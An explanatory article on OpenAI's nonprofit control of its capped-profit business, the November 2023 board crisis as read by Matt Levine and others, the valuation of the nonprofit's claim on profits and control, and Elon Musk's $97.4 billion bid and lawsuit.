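# Matt Levine's Money Stuff on OpenAI's restructuring, the Musk lawsuit and nonprofit control

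## Levine, OpenAI's structure and the November 2023 board fight

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity. The charity was founded in 2015. Its leaders set up a business beneath it in 2019 because building advanced AI cost more than donors would give, and the two have been in tension ever since over who directs the work and who collects the profits. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days. OpenAI later proposed to end the charity's control, backed away from that plan in 2025, and went to trial in 2026 against Elon Musk, one of its founders.

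Matt Levine has written about the dispute in Money Stuff, his weekday finance newsletter for Bloomberg Opinion. He used to do the kind of work he now writes about, first as a mergers lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz and then for four years at Goldman Sachs, where he sold derivatives to companies. Money Stuff began around February 2015. It had 150,000 subscribers by October 2020, according to a New York Times profile summarized in *Levine: The Bloomberg columnist who makes sense of Wall Street* (Roush, 2020). Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025) reports 500,000 readers. His readers are mostly traders, financiers and technology people, and Levine assumes that many of them know the day's subject better than he does. He often writes imaginary conversations, such as one in which a company and its investors argue over the fine print of their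 contract.

Levine told Olunkwa (2026), in the interview *Matt Levine*, that a nonprofit parent controlling a for-profit subsidiary "almost guarantees internal friction", and that he was more interested in how the structure produced trouble than in the personalities. This account of his views is partial because it relies on that interview and on other writers' quotations from his OpenAI columns, not on the columns themselves. Few independent writers have quoted those columns.

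### The charity and the company beneath it

The original OpenAI was a tax-exempt Delaware non-stock corporation, as the economist Luigi Zingales explained in *Profit or Purpose?*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode. A non-stock corporation has no shares, and so no shareholders to elect or remove its board. OpenAI's early supporters pledged $1 billion, according to Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees opposed the later restructuring, puts actual donations at $130.5 million.

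That was far too little for the computing power OpenAI wanted. In March 2019 it announced a new entity, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019, *OpenAI LP*). The OpenAI nonprofit ran this limited partnership as general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners, entitled to a share of the proceeds. A limited liability company, with Microsoft as a minority owner, later served the same purpose.

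The cap limited each investor's profits to a fixed multiple of the amount she invested, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the multiple was 100. An investor who put in $1 million could therefore receive at most $100 million. If her share of the profits came to $250 million, the other $150 million would go to the nonprofit. Finance people call a rule that divides profits in tiers a profit waterfall, and Fortune (2023) used that term for OpenAI's version.

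OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately, and in 2019 it expected later rounds to get lower multiples. But the cap may have been set to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects press reports. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change, which would double a cap in just under four years. More fundamentally, Weiss doubts that a cap restrains investors who are not there for the profits. A large technology company may care more about getting early access to the models or selling computing power to the startup, and a cap limits neither.

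Besides this limited upside, investors had very few rights they could enforce. They and the employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's duty to its mission ahead of their own financial stakes. Under the company's operating agreement, which Ben Thompson quoted in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, the business might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research.

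OpenAI's investors could not dismiss anybody either. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could fire its chief executive. *Non-profit motives* (The Economist, 2023) explains that a majority of the directors could add or remove directors, so nobody outside the board had a vote on who sat on it. OpenAI's rules also let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. One interviewee told Fortune (2023) that it is unusual for people who put up so much capital to have no say over it.

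Altman publicized this. He told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. A month later, he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important," in an interview that Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

### Charity law and the public benefit corporation

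The directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them, but a charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI able to do most intellectual work that people do), benefits all of humanity. Not for Private Gain relies on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which a Delaware court held that the people in control of a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets.

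Although the duty is owed to humanity, usually only a charity's own directors and the state attorney general have standing to enforce it, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains. For OpenAI, that means the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, and California, where it operates and holds its assets. Their authority also extended to the for-profit company because, as a follow-up letter to *Not for Private Gain* pointed out, the company had rewritten its managers' duties by contract to match the nonprofit's.

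A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, and it protects a mission less strongly than a charity, whose purpose outranks profit. In Delaware, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and courts defer heavily to directors who have no conflict of interest. Weiss thinks the form adds little, since directors of a normal corporation can already favor safety if they can plausibly tie it to long-term value. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, was a PBC from the start. OpenAI's business became one only in October 2025, so in November 2023 the stricter charity rule applied to everyone at OpenAI.

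### Five days in November

A week before the crisis, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still praising OpenAI's nonprofit structure. He asked a conference in Paris whether people would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company that one man controls, meaning Meta. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* opens with the remark, which already looked misguided when the article was published.

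The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman, who had not been at the meeting, quit the same day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the next three days. By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday the board instead brought in Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, all of whom Microsoft had promised jobs, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated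 the two men and resigned.

By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. The new board consisted of former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor, former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member who stayed from the old board. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer.

### Levine's hypothetical

Levine wrote on the Monday, while the outcome was still open. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog, Levine (2023) tells a story that reads like the end of a fairy tale. The investors wail and gnash their teeth, but "that is what they agreed to", and they have no legal recourse. The board and the new chief executive write them a check for their capped return, say goodbye, and go back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. A benign superintelligence then solves everyone's problems, nobody needs any Microsoft products,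 and capitalism comes to an end.

The joke is close to an accurate reading of the documents. The board had the right to choose the chief executive. The investors had signed papers that put the mission ahead of their money, they had no board seats from which to object, and they could claim at most the capped return. The imaginary board is, if anything, generous to them, because the real operating agreement did not oblige the company to distribute any profit. Anyone who took the contracts at face value in November 2023 should have expected the board to win.

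Microsoft had invested or promised about $13 billion. At the first-round cap of 100 times, the check to Microsoft could be as much as $1.3 trillion. Microsoft's own cap may well have been lower, but OpenAI's revenue at the time was only a little over $1 billion, so it could write a check on anything like that scale only after the superintelligence had arrived. To get that far, the charity needed years of other people's money and the continued work of its staff, and the board could not secure either by passing a resolution.

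Levine saw this too, in another passage published the same day and quoted in Aspan (2023), *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*. He wrote that formal power over OpenAI lay entirely with its directors and not with its investors, "But they have the money." The board could technically go on running OpenAI forever, but he asked what the point of controlling it would be if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft. So it would be a mistake to treat the fairy tale as a failed forecast.

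Events followed the second passage. The directors gave way because otherwise the company would have had almost no employees left. No court or regulator had overruled them, and no investor had found a clause to use against them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, recalled Altman's old assurance that the board could fire him, and told Guest and Meaker that it turned out the board could not. Strictly, the board could fire Altman and did, but it could not keep him out and still have a company.

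Microsoft's position made the threat credible. Stuttaford (2023), in *AI: Corporate Governance – Who's in Charge?*, drew on Bloomberg's reporting that Microsoft held a broad license to OpenAI's models and owned the supercomputer that trained them. With OpenAI's staff, it could have built a close copy. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for people who are not traditional shareholders but hold large stakes in a startup's future profits. OpenAI had carefully limited its investors' power but had given equity to several hundred employees whom it could not replace. The employees' financial interest therefore aligned with Microsoft's, though this does not prove that they acted for the money. Their letter accused the board of incompetence and of undermining the mission.

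The board's surrender also has a less cynical explanation. Weiss argues that even directors whose interests match society's perfectly may give in if the startup would otherwise fail and leave society worse off. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued under a company with no charity controlling it, so the directors' duty to the charity's purpose might itself have been a reason to give in. Under OpenAI's charter, however, the mission is fulfilled if someone else builds safe and beneficial AGI, so OpenAI's survival was never the purpose. The board could in principle have let the company collapse, but it would have had to believe that Microsoft, the available alternative, would be a better steward of the technology.

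### Thompson's verdict on the nonprofit form

Thompson published his analysis in Stratechery after Microsoft's announcement and before Altman's return. He agreed that the board was within its rights, since its job was not to make money and it could fire Altman if it believed he was failing the mission. He also allowed that it might have had good cause. But he thought the board had no leverage, because OpenAI lacked the capital to be independent. It had given Microsoft rights to its technology in exchange for computing credits. Now a charity devoted to safe AI was about to hand its work, and probably much of its talent, to one of the largest for-profit companies in the world. Thompson concluded from this that a for-profit corporation is the only right way to organize a company.

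Thompson and Levine give the same account up to that last step, which is the weak one. Organizations other than charities also depend on rich suppliers, and Thompson himself thought that Anthropic, with its partners Google and Amazon, looked tenuous as a standalone company. A for-profit OpenAI would have needed the same computers. Its investors would have had board seats, but this would have avoided the clash mainly by removing the party that objected. Nonprofit control can also work elsewhere. Aspan mentions Patagonia and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, where a business earns money and a nonprofit spends it. But those businesses fund themselves, while OpenAI had to keep going back to investors for billions. Thompson announced a broader failure than the one that occurred in November 2023, when a charity failed to control a company it could not fund.

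*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a Columbia Law School blog post, argues that the press should have focused on the charity and its purposes instead of Altman. The charity's legal position survived the board fight, and the new directors inherited the same duty as the old ones. Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, doubted that the nonprofit was still honoring that duty, and urged California's attorney general to investigate whether the business now controlled the charity in practice. It noted that California nonprofits can be dissolved for failing to carry out their purposes.

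Investors had the opposite worry, because the firing had shown them what a nonprofit board could do to their money. Friendlier directors did not entirely reassure them. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* guesses that even a "fig-leaf" obligation to put humanity above shareholder value kept them nervous, and participants in a later funding round made their money conditional on a change to the structure.

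## Autumn 2024: what the nonprofit's stake was worth

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The new investors required it to become a public benefit corporation within two years or return the money with 9% interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* Repayment after two years would total about $7.8 billion. Other reports differ on the details. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, gives the rate as 10% in *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. The New York Times, quoted in Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, reported that the investment would turn into debt. Either way, the investors would become creditors of a company that was short of cash.

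The change would ease the investors' worries about the charity's board. It would also put no limit on how much they could make, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) points out.

The repayment clause may have been less of a threat than it looked. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that anyone who had invested at a valuation under $200 billion would ask for a refund once OpenAI was worth $500 billion. But that was a year later, and in October 2024 nobody could count on the price tripling. If it had fallen instead, the investors would have wanted their money back just when OpenAI was least able to repay it.

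The condition created a problem for the OpenAI nonprofit. Anyone who takes a charity's assets for private gain has to pay full market value. The investors wanted the nonprofit to give up its claim on profits above the caps and its control of the company, but neither asset had a market price. Valuation experts could not tell Transformer whether the nonprofit should get closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

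### How the claim on profits works

An example with invented numbers shows why the nonprofit's claim is hard to price. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company and agree to cap their share of the profits at $100 billion. They take 80% of the profits until they reach the cap, and a nonprofit takes the other 20%. After that, the nonprofit takes everything. The last column of the table shows what the nonprofit would get if it swapped this for a fixed 26% of the profits, the share OpenAI's nonprofit ended up with in 2025.

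| Total profits | Investors, with the cap | Nonprofit, with the cap | Nonprofit, with a fixed 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| $125 billion | $100 billion | $25 billion | $32.5 billion |
| $135 billion | $100 billion | $35 billion | about $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The investors reach their cap when total profits hit $125 billion, and every further dollar goes to the nonprofit. The fixed share is better for the nonprofit until profits reach about $135 billion, and worse after that. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $640 billion less from the fixed share than under the cap.

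So the price of the claim depends on how likely the very large outcomes are, which an average profit forecast doesn't show. If the same invented company is certain to make $100 billion, the nonprofit gets $20 billion. If it instead has a one-in-ten chance of making $1 trillion and otherwise makes nothing, average profits are still $100 billion, but the nonprofit's average take is $90 billion. A fixed 26% share would be worth $26 billion in both cases. The nonprofit holds something close to a call option, which pays only above a set level and gains value as the outcome gets more uncertain.

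Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put a more extreme version to Rose Chan Loui, who runs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school. If OpenAI had a 1% chance of making $100 trillion and a 99% chance of making nothing, he said, the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $1 trillion. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the claim would be worth almost nothing.

### Where the caps ran out

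OpenAI's real profit waterfall had more tiers. Under deal documents that Fortune saw in January 2023, a group called "first close partners" would recover its investment first. Microsoft would then get 75% of profits until it had recovered its own investment. After that, Microsoft's share would fall to 49%, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

According to the documents, Microsoft could make at most $92 billion in total on its $13 billion investment, and the venture capitalists who were then buying employees' shares could make up to $150 billion. Microsoft's cap was therefore about seven times its investment, far below the 100 times that OpenAI offered its first investors. This fits Altman's 2021 remark, recorded in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap was by then in single digits.

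Levine estimated that the caps ran out at about $272 billion. Mowshowitz reports the figure without Levine's calculation, so it is unclear whether it is the most that investors could collect or the total profit at which they would have collected that maximum. The two caps in Fortune's documents add up to $242 billion, excluding OpenAI's earliest backers and everyone who invested later. Levine's figure is about what those documents would lead one to expect, though he may have reached it another way.

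Other people put the threshold far higher. Chan Loui assumed on 80,000 Hours that Microsoft's cap was the full 100 times its investment, so the nonprofit would get nothing until profits had passed $1 trillion. Wiblin had heard both $200 billion and $1 trillion. Fortune's documents are better evidence than either because they come from the deal itself, and they support the lower end, though they describe a deal that had not yet closed. If the caps rose by 20% a year from 2025, as the press reported, a total of $272 billion would pass $1 trillion in a little over seven years, and the nonprofit's claim would shrink every year without compensation.

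Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate of the caps was low even when Levine made it, and that money OpenAI raised later should be added to it. He concedes this even though higher caps make the nonprofit's claim worth less and he believes the nonprofit was badly underpaid. He doesn't think it changes the answer, because most of the money he thinks OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. In those futures, the nonprofit would get the larger part even under the highest estimate of the caps.

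### From $37.5 billion to $30.9 trillion

The number in the press that autumn was much smaller. OpenAI reportedly planned to give the nonprofit shares worth around $37.5 billion, a little under a quarter of the company at the new valuation. Chan Loui treated this as the low end of the range.

Chan Loui got her upper figure from OpenAI's tax return, which stated that the nonprofit had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. She inferred from this that the nonprofit had a right to no more than 50% of future profits. Half of $157 billion is $78.5 billion. She told Transformer that this reading was likely but not certain. The figure covers only the claim on profits and adds nothing for control.

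The inference doesn't fit a waterfall well, because it treats the nonprofit's share as a fixed half of the profits, when the real share depended on how much OpenAI made. If investors could collect at most $272 billion, the nonprofit would get more than half of the total once profits passed $544 billion, even if it received nothing until investors reached their caps. The $78.5 billion is a sensible ceiling if OpenAI becomes a large, ordinary technology company, but it is of little use if OpenAI builds AGI, which is the case the caps were written for.

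There are only projections for that case. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has used standard economic models to estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Obsolete combined this work with Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share and arrived at $30.9 trillion for the company. Microsoft would get less than 1% of that and the nonprofit nearly all of it.

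Mowshowitz wants the nonprofit to get more, but he calls this calculation "deeply silly", partly because extra profits bring diminishing returns. A charity with $30 trillion can't do a thousand times as much good as one with $30 billion, and OpenAI had warned investors that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The nonprofit would receive the most money in the futures where money may matter least. Lovely answers that if the numbers are a fantasy, OpenAI did much to create it, since Altman once said the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe."

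The $30.9 trillion also assumes that OpenAI succeeds, so it has to be multiplied by the chance of success. If that chance were one in 200, that outcome alone would be worth about $155 billion, almost the entire price that investors put on OpenAI in October 2024. They evidently thought success was less likely than that, or discounted it heavily for the years of waiting. But their price is a poor guide to the value of profits above the caps, because investors with capped returns have no reason to pay for those profits, and these investors could not yet be sure that their caps would be removed. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, an article on Musk's later bid of $97.4 billion, quotes Michael Dorff, a corporate law specialist at UCLA. He said in October 2024 that AGI within five years could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money", and that the question would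 probably end up in court.

OpenAI had an argument for a lower price. Altman wrote in 2025 that the caps made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." Competition holds profits down, so the nonprofit would be giving up money it was unlikely to receive. Lovely and Chan Loui both reply that investors would hardly bother to fight a cap they never expected to reach. Their reply shows that the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps was worth something, but not how much. Even a small chance of hitting the cap lowers what a buyer will pay for a share today, and investors may simply have wanted ordinary stock they could value and sell.

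Mowshowitz objects that new investors might well have refused a cap, but OpenAI could have sold them uncapped shares and left the old caps in place. Microsoft and the other early backers had already invested on the old terms. Lifting their caps was a gift that the need to raise more money does not explain.

### Paying for control

Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company. This control premium is typically 20% to 30% and can reach 70%, according to Obsolete, while Chan Loui had heard 40%. A premium of 20% to 40% on OpenAI's $157 billion valuation would be $31 billion to $63 billion. The whole valuation may not be the right base, however, because the nonprofit controlled all of the company but perhaps had a claim on only half the profits. A 40% premium on half the valuation would be $31 billion.

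Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company is worth $100 billion with the charity in charge and $150 billion without it. The investors could then pay the charity up to $50 billion to give up control and be no worse off.

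Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to be paid for losing control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of the investment firm Hangar Management, said the law does not require a buyout to compensate the nonprofit for control separately from its share of the valuation, though she thought the nonprofit should benefit from the change. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz believe the nonprofit must receive compensation for everything of value it loses, including control and the company's dedication to a charitable purpose.

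Blackistone's view has some commercial logic. A buyer normally pays a control premium because she gains control. Chan Loui herself acknowledged that OpenAI's shares might be so widely held after the restructuring that nobody would have control. In that case, there would be no obvious person to charge. But the investors would still gain as a group from getting rid of a board that could put the mission ahead of their returns. If a charity has to get full value for its assets, it is hard to see why it should give up control, the asset the investors most wanted it to lose, for free. Chan Loui understood that the nonprofit's own lawyers accepted a premium in principle, so the practical argument was already about the amount.

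The nonprofit's control and its claim on profits were also harder to separate than a valuation would suggest. According to Chan Loui, investors would lose their share of profits and Microsoft would lose its rights to new technology once the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI. The nonprofit therefore had every reason to argue that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had every reason to dispute it. Without control, the nonprofit could not make that decision, and its claim on profits would be worth less.

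Some people thought no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. A former OpenAI employee asked Obsolete to imagine that in 1943 a nonprofit with a mission to make nuclear technology benefit humanity had a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project, and asked how much it should sell that interest for. Dorff agreed that he could see no sum that would let the OpenAI nonprofit pursue its mission better than control did. Wiblin argued that foundations working on AI have struggled to spend more than a few billion dollars well, and that much of the important work can only happen inside the companies that build the models.

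This argument is persuasive if the nonprofit could actually use its control, and November 2023 is the obvious reason to doubt that it could. The nonprofit's accounts for 2022 showed about $19 million in assets, while its subsidiary was now worth $157 billion. Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless", but she also speculated that it might already have lost control, and that the best it could hope for was to "take the money and run." She also saw a case for selling, because the nonprofit existed to develop AGI safely and could not do that if investors refused to fund it or a rival built AGI first.

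It is uncertain how many investors would have refused to invest. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many had declined because of the nonprofit's role. Zingales thought that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limited fundraising, and that the real aim was to escape the duty to humanity. His argument is weaker for caps of seven times.

If the nonprofit did sell, it mattered whether it got cash or shares. It might not be able to sell shares in a private company for years, and Wiblin argued that its money could do the most good in the years before AGI. But shares would let it keep some of the upside that made its old claim valuable. Chan Loui favored a mix of cash and shares, with some voting shares so that the nonprofit could at least speak up.

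All of this assumed that somebody would bargain hard for the nonprofit. Legally, a sale like this is supposed to happen at arm's length, as if between strangers. But Altman sat on the nonprofit's board, ran the company that was trying to leave its control, and was now seeking shares of his own. Employees' shares would also be worth more if the nonprofit got less. Chan Loui thought Altman could present his case to the board but could not join its deliberations or vote. She hoped the newer directors, whom most people took to be friendly to him, would use their own judgment.

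In the closest precedent, a number of nonprofit health organizations became for-profit companies and left large foundations behind. Horwitz, who has studied these conversions, cautions that some of the foundations should have received much more than they did.

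## Musk's lawsuit and his $97.4 billion bid, 2024 to 2026

In February 2025 Elon Musk and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than twice what OpenAI reportedly planned to give the nonprofit. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He was already suing to stop the restructuring. The bid made it harder for OpenAI to pay the nonprofit a low price, but it also gave OpenAI an argument against Musk in court. Musk lost the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

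### The donations and the emails

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Earlier court papers put the sum at more than $44 million. In its April 2025 countersuit, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't.

Musk first sued in February 2024, in a California state court. He argued that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange and a blog post together formed a contract. He dropped the case in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. In August he sued again in federal court. By November he had 26 claims, including antitrust violations and racketeering, and had added Microsoft as a defendant.

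The two claims that mattered most in the end were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Someone who gives money for a charitable purpose can create a trust, and whoever holds the money must then use it for that purpose. Musk said that his donations had created such a trust, that it required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit, and that Altman and Brockman had breached it. The unjust enrichment claim was that the defendants had kept a benefit they had no fair right to keep.

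Musk had no gift agreement, so he relied on emails. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk offered this exchange as evidence that his money came with a condition. OpenAI also quoted Musk's message, but presented it as his reaction to having just failed to get control.

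In OpenAI's account, Musk had demanded to be chief executive of the new company, with most of the shares and a majority of the board. He said he needed $80 billion for a colony on Mars, and he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for the purpose of creating the new company. His co-founders refused, and Sutskever warned him against creating an "AGI dictatorship." Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. He knew in advance that OpenAI would set up its capped-profit company in 2019, turned down an offer of equity and did not object.

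These are one side's allegations, though the filing supports several of them with Musk's own messages. They make it hard to believe that he objected to a for-profit OpenAI on principle. But they don't settle the legal question, because Musk could have preferred a company of his own and still given money to OpenAI as a charity. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain.

### The offer

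On 10 February 2025 Musk's litigation lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent offering $97.375 billion for all the nonprofit's assets, which in practice meant its control of the company and its claim on profits above the investors' caps. *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) described it as a cash bid and named the backers as Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital, Atreides Management, Vy Capital, Joe Lonsdale's 8VC and Ari Emanuel's investment fund. xAI was also part of the group. Levine wrote a column about the bid the next day.

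The group promised to match any higher offer. Musk's lawyers later told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped converting to a for-profit, so he was offering to buy the charity's assets only if the charity was going to part with them anyway.

Altman answered on social media with "no thank you" and a counteroffer to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, Chan Loui said she thought his reply was a slip because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board. The board commissioned legal and financial analyses of the bid and unanimously rejected it on 14 February.

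### How the bid set a floor

The insiders owed the charity full market value, but without a market price it was hard to prove that their valuation was too low. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in late January that the nonprofit might get only around $30 billion. After Musk's bid, the board could not accept that figure without explaining to the attorneys general why it had turned down three times as much.

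Musk's bid could have an effect even if he never bought anything, because OpenAI planned to pay the nonprofit in shares, and a higher price for the nonprofit would leave less of the company for investors and employees. At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, $97.4 billion would be 62% of the company. SoftBank was now discussing an investment at a higher valuation, which Chan Loui put at $260 billion and Ghaffary and Metz at up to $300 billion. At $300 billion, Musk's price would be 32%.

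The control premium also affects whether $97.4 billion was a good price. The table below starts with the 25% stake that OpenAI reportedly had in mind for the nonprofit. It then adds a 30% premium, the top of the usual range, calculated first on the stake alone and then on the whole company.

| Value of the company | 25% stake | Stake plus 30% of the stake | Stake plus 30% of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
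| $157 billion | $39 billion | $51 billion | $86 billion |
| $260 billion | $65 billion | $85 billion | $143 billion |
| $300 billion | $75 billion | $98 billion | $165 billion |

Musk's bid is higher than every figure in the first row. At a $300 billion valuation, it only about equals the smaller estimate with a premium. Chan Loui likewise thought the bid might be enough at the old valuation but was less sure at $260 billion.

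Obsolete applied premiums of 20% to 70% to the whole company, at the $300 billion valuation, and concluded that control alone could be worth $60 billion to $210 billion. Applying the premium to the whole company makes sense because the buyer in an ordinary takeover pays it on every share, and the OpenAI nonprofit held all the control, however small its share of the profits. On that view, Musk's offer was a minimum, and a charity that bargained hard could have asked for more.

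The bid could set a floor only if it was a real offer, and OpenAI called it a sham. OpenAI said the letter contained no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. One of them, Ron Baron, told CNBC that he had committed $5 million and suggested that the point was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in one of Iain Banks's science fiction novels.

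OpenAI had an obvious interest in belittling the bid, but Baron's remarks are damaging because he was supposedly one of the people paying for it. Chan Loui thought the attorneys general would judge the offer by the evidence Musk could produce for it. She also expected Musk to ask where OpenAI would get the money, since it had offered the charity only shares.

Musk's promise to match higher offers could have kept other buyers away. A rival bidder would win only by paying more than Musk thought the assets were worth, and would have to spend time and money finding that out. So the bid could raise the price insiders had to pay without starting a real auction.

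### Could the charity's board refuse?

Under Delaware's 1986 *Revlon* rule, directors who have decided to sell control of an ordinary company must try to get the best price for its shareholders. If they haven't decided to sell, they can usually reject a bid. A charity's directors must instead consider how a sale would affect its purpose, so a high price matters only if the charity can do more for that purpose with the money than with the asset.

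Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Bloomberg that OpenAI's board was on "perfectly solid footing" in refusing, but could not ignore what the bid implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets. Chan Loui agreed that the board did not have to accept. But she thought the directors had to consider unsolicited offers and have reasons for rejecting them, because OpenAI had opened the market by announcing that it would restructure and compensate the nonprofit.

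OpenAI's directors had several possible reasons to reject the bid. Musk owned a competitor, which might raise antitrust problems, and he might not have the money. Chan Loui also expected him to want control of the nonprofit's board, because an organization that rescues a struggling nonprofit usually gets to name most of its directors. The directors could reasonably worry about whom Musk would choose. The board's lawyer, Andrew Nussbaum, said it was not up to a competitor to decide what was best for OpenAI's mission.

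Encode, an advocacy group that supported Musk's attempt to block the conversion, argued in a court brief that the nonprofit should not sell control over AGI development to anyone.

The case for taking Musk's offer seriously rested on the charity's purpose as well as the money. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would give up control and fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. Chan Loui explained that a charity can change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that the new purpose must stay as close as possible to the old. She doubted that OpenAI's plan met this test. Musk said he wanted the nonprofit to return to its original purpose. If he proposed independent AI experts as directors, the board would find it harder to object to them.

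But Musk's offer had the same weakness as OpenAI's plan. If the charity sold all its assets, it would have a lot of money but would lose control of the company, and he was suing to prevent that loss of control. To keep the charity in charge, he would have to take over its board instead, and he had not explained how that would work.

The refusal was easy to defend as long as the nonprofit meant to keep control, but much harder if it planned to give up control for $30 billion or $40 billion. The directors would then have to show that a company run by Altman was so much better for humanity than one run by Musk that the charity should give up more than $50 billion. That may be true, but people who worked with Altman every day were poorly placed to judge it.

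### The lawsuit in 2025

Musk had asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to freeze the conversion until the trial. To get the order, he had to show that he was likely to win, that he would otherwise suffer harm no court could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favored stopping OpenAI. She refused on 4 March 2025 in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She found his emails suggestive but called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up."

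The rest of her reasoning was more favorable to Musk. She wrote that if a trust existed and was breached, the balance of fairness would favor him, and that preventing a breach would be in the public interest. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes irreparable harm. For the purposes of that motion, she let Musk sue as a donor, which donors to a charity usually cannot do. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), read the order to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the judge needed more evidence.

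OpenAI had asked the judge to consider the bid as well. It argued that Musk could not try to buy the charity's assets himself while claiming that nobody may transfer them for private gain. Musk's lawyers called the bid letter irrelevant. The judge did not need the letter to reach her decision, but she noted in a footnote that it undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

Musk's lawsuit and his bid can be consistent, since a person can believe that a charity shouldn't sell but should get a proper price if it does. His offer to withdraw the bid fits that reading, but it also fits OpenAI's view that he mainly wanted to obstruct a competitor.

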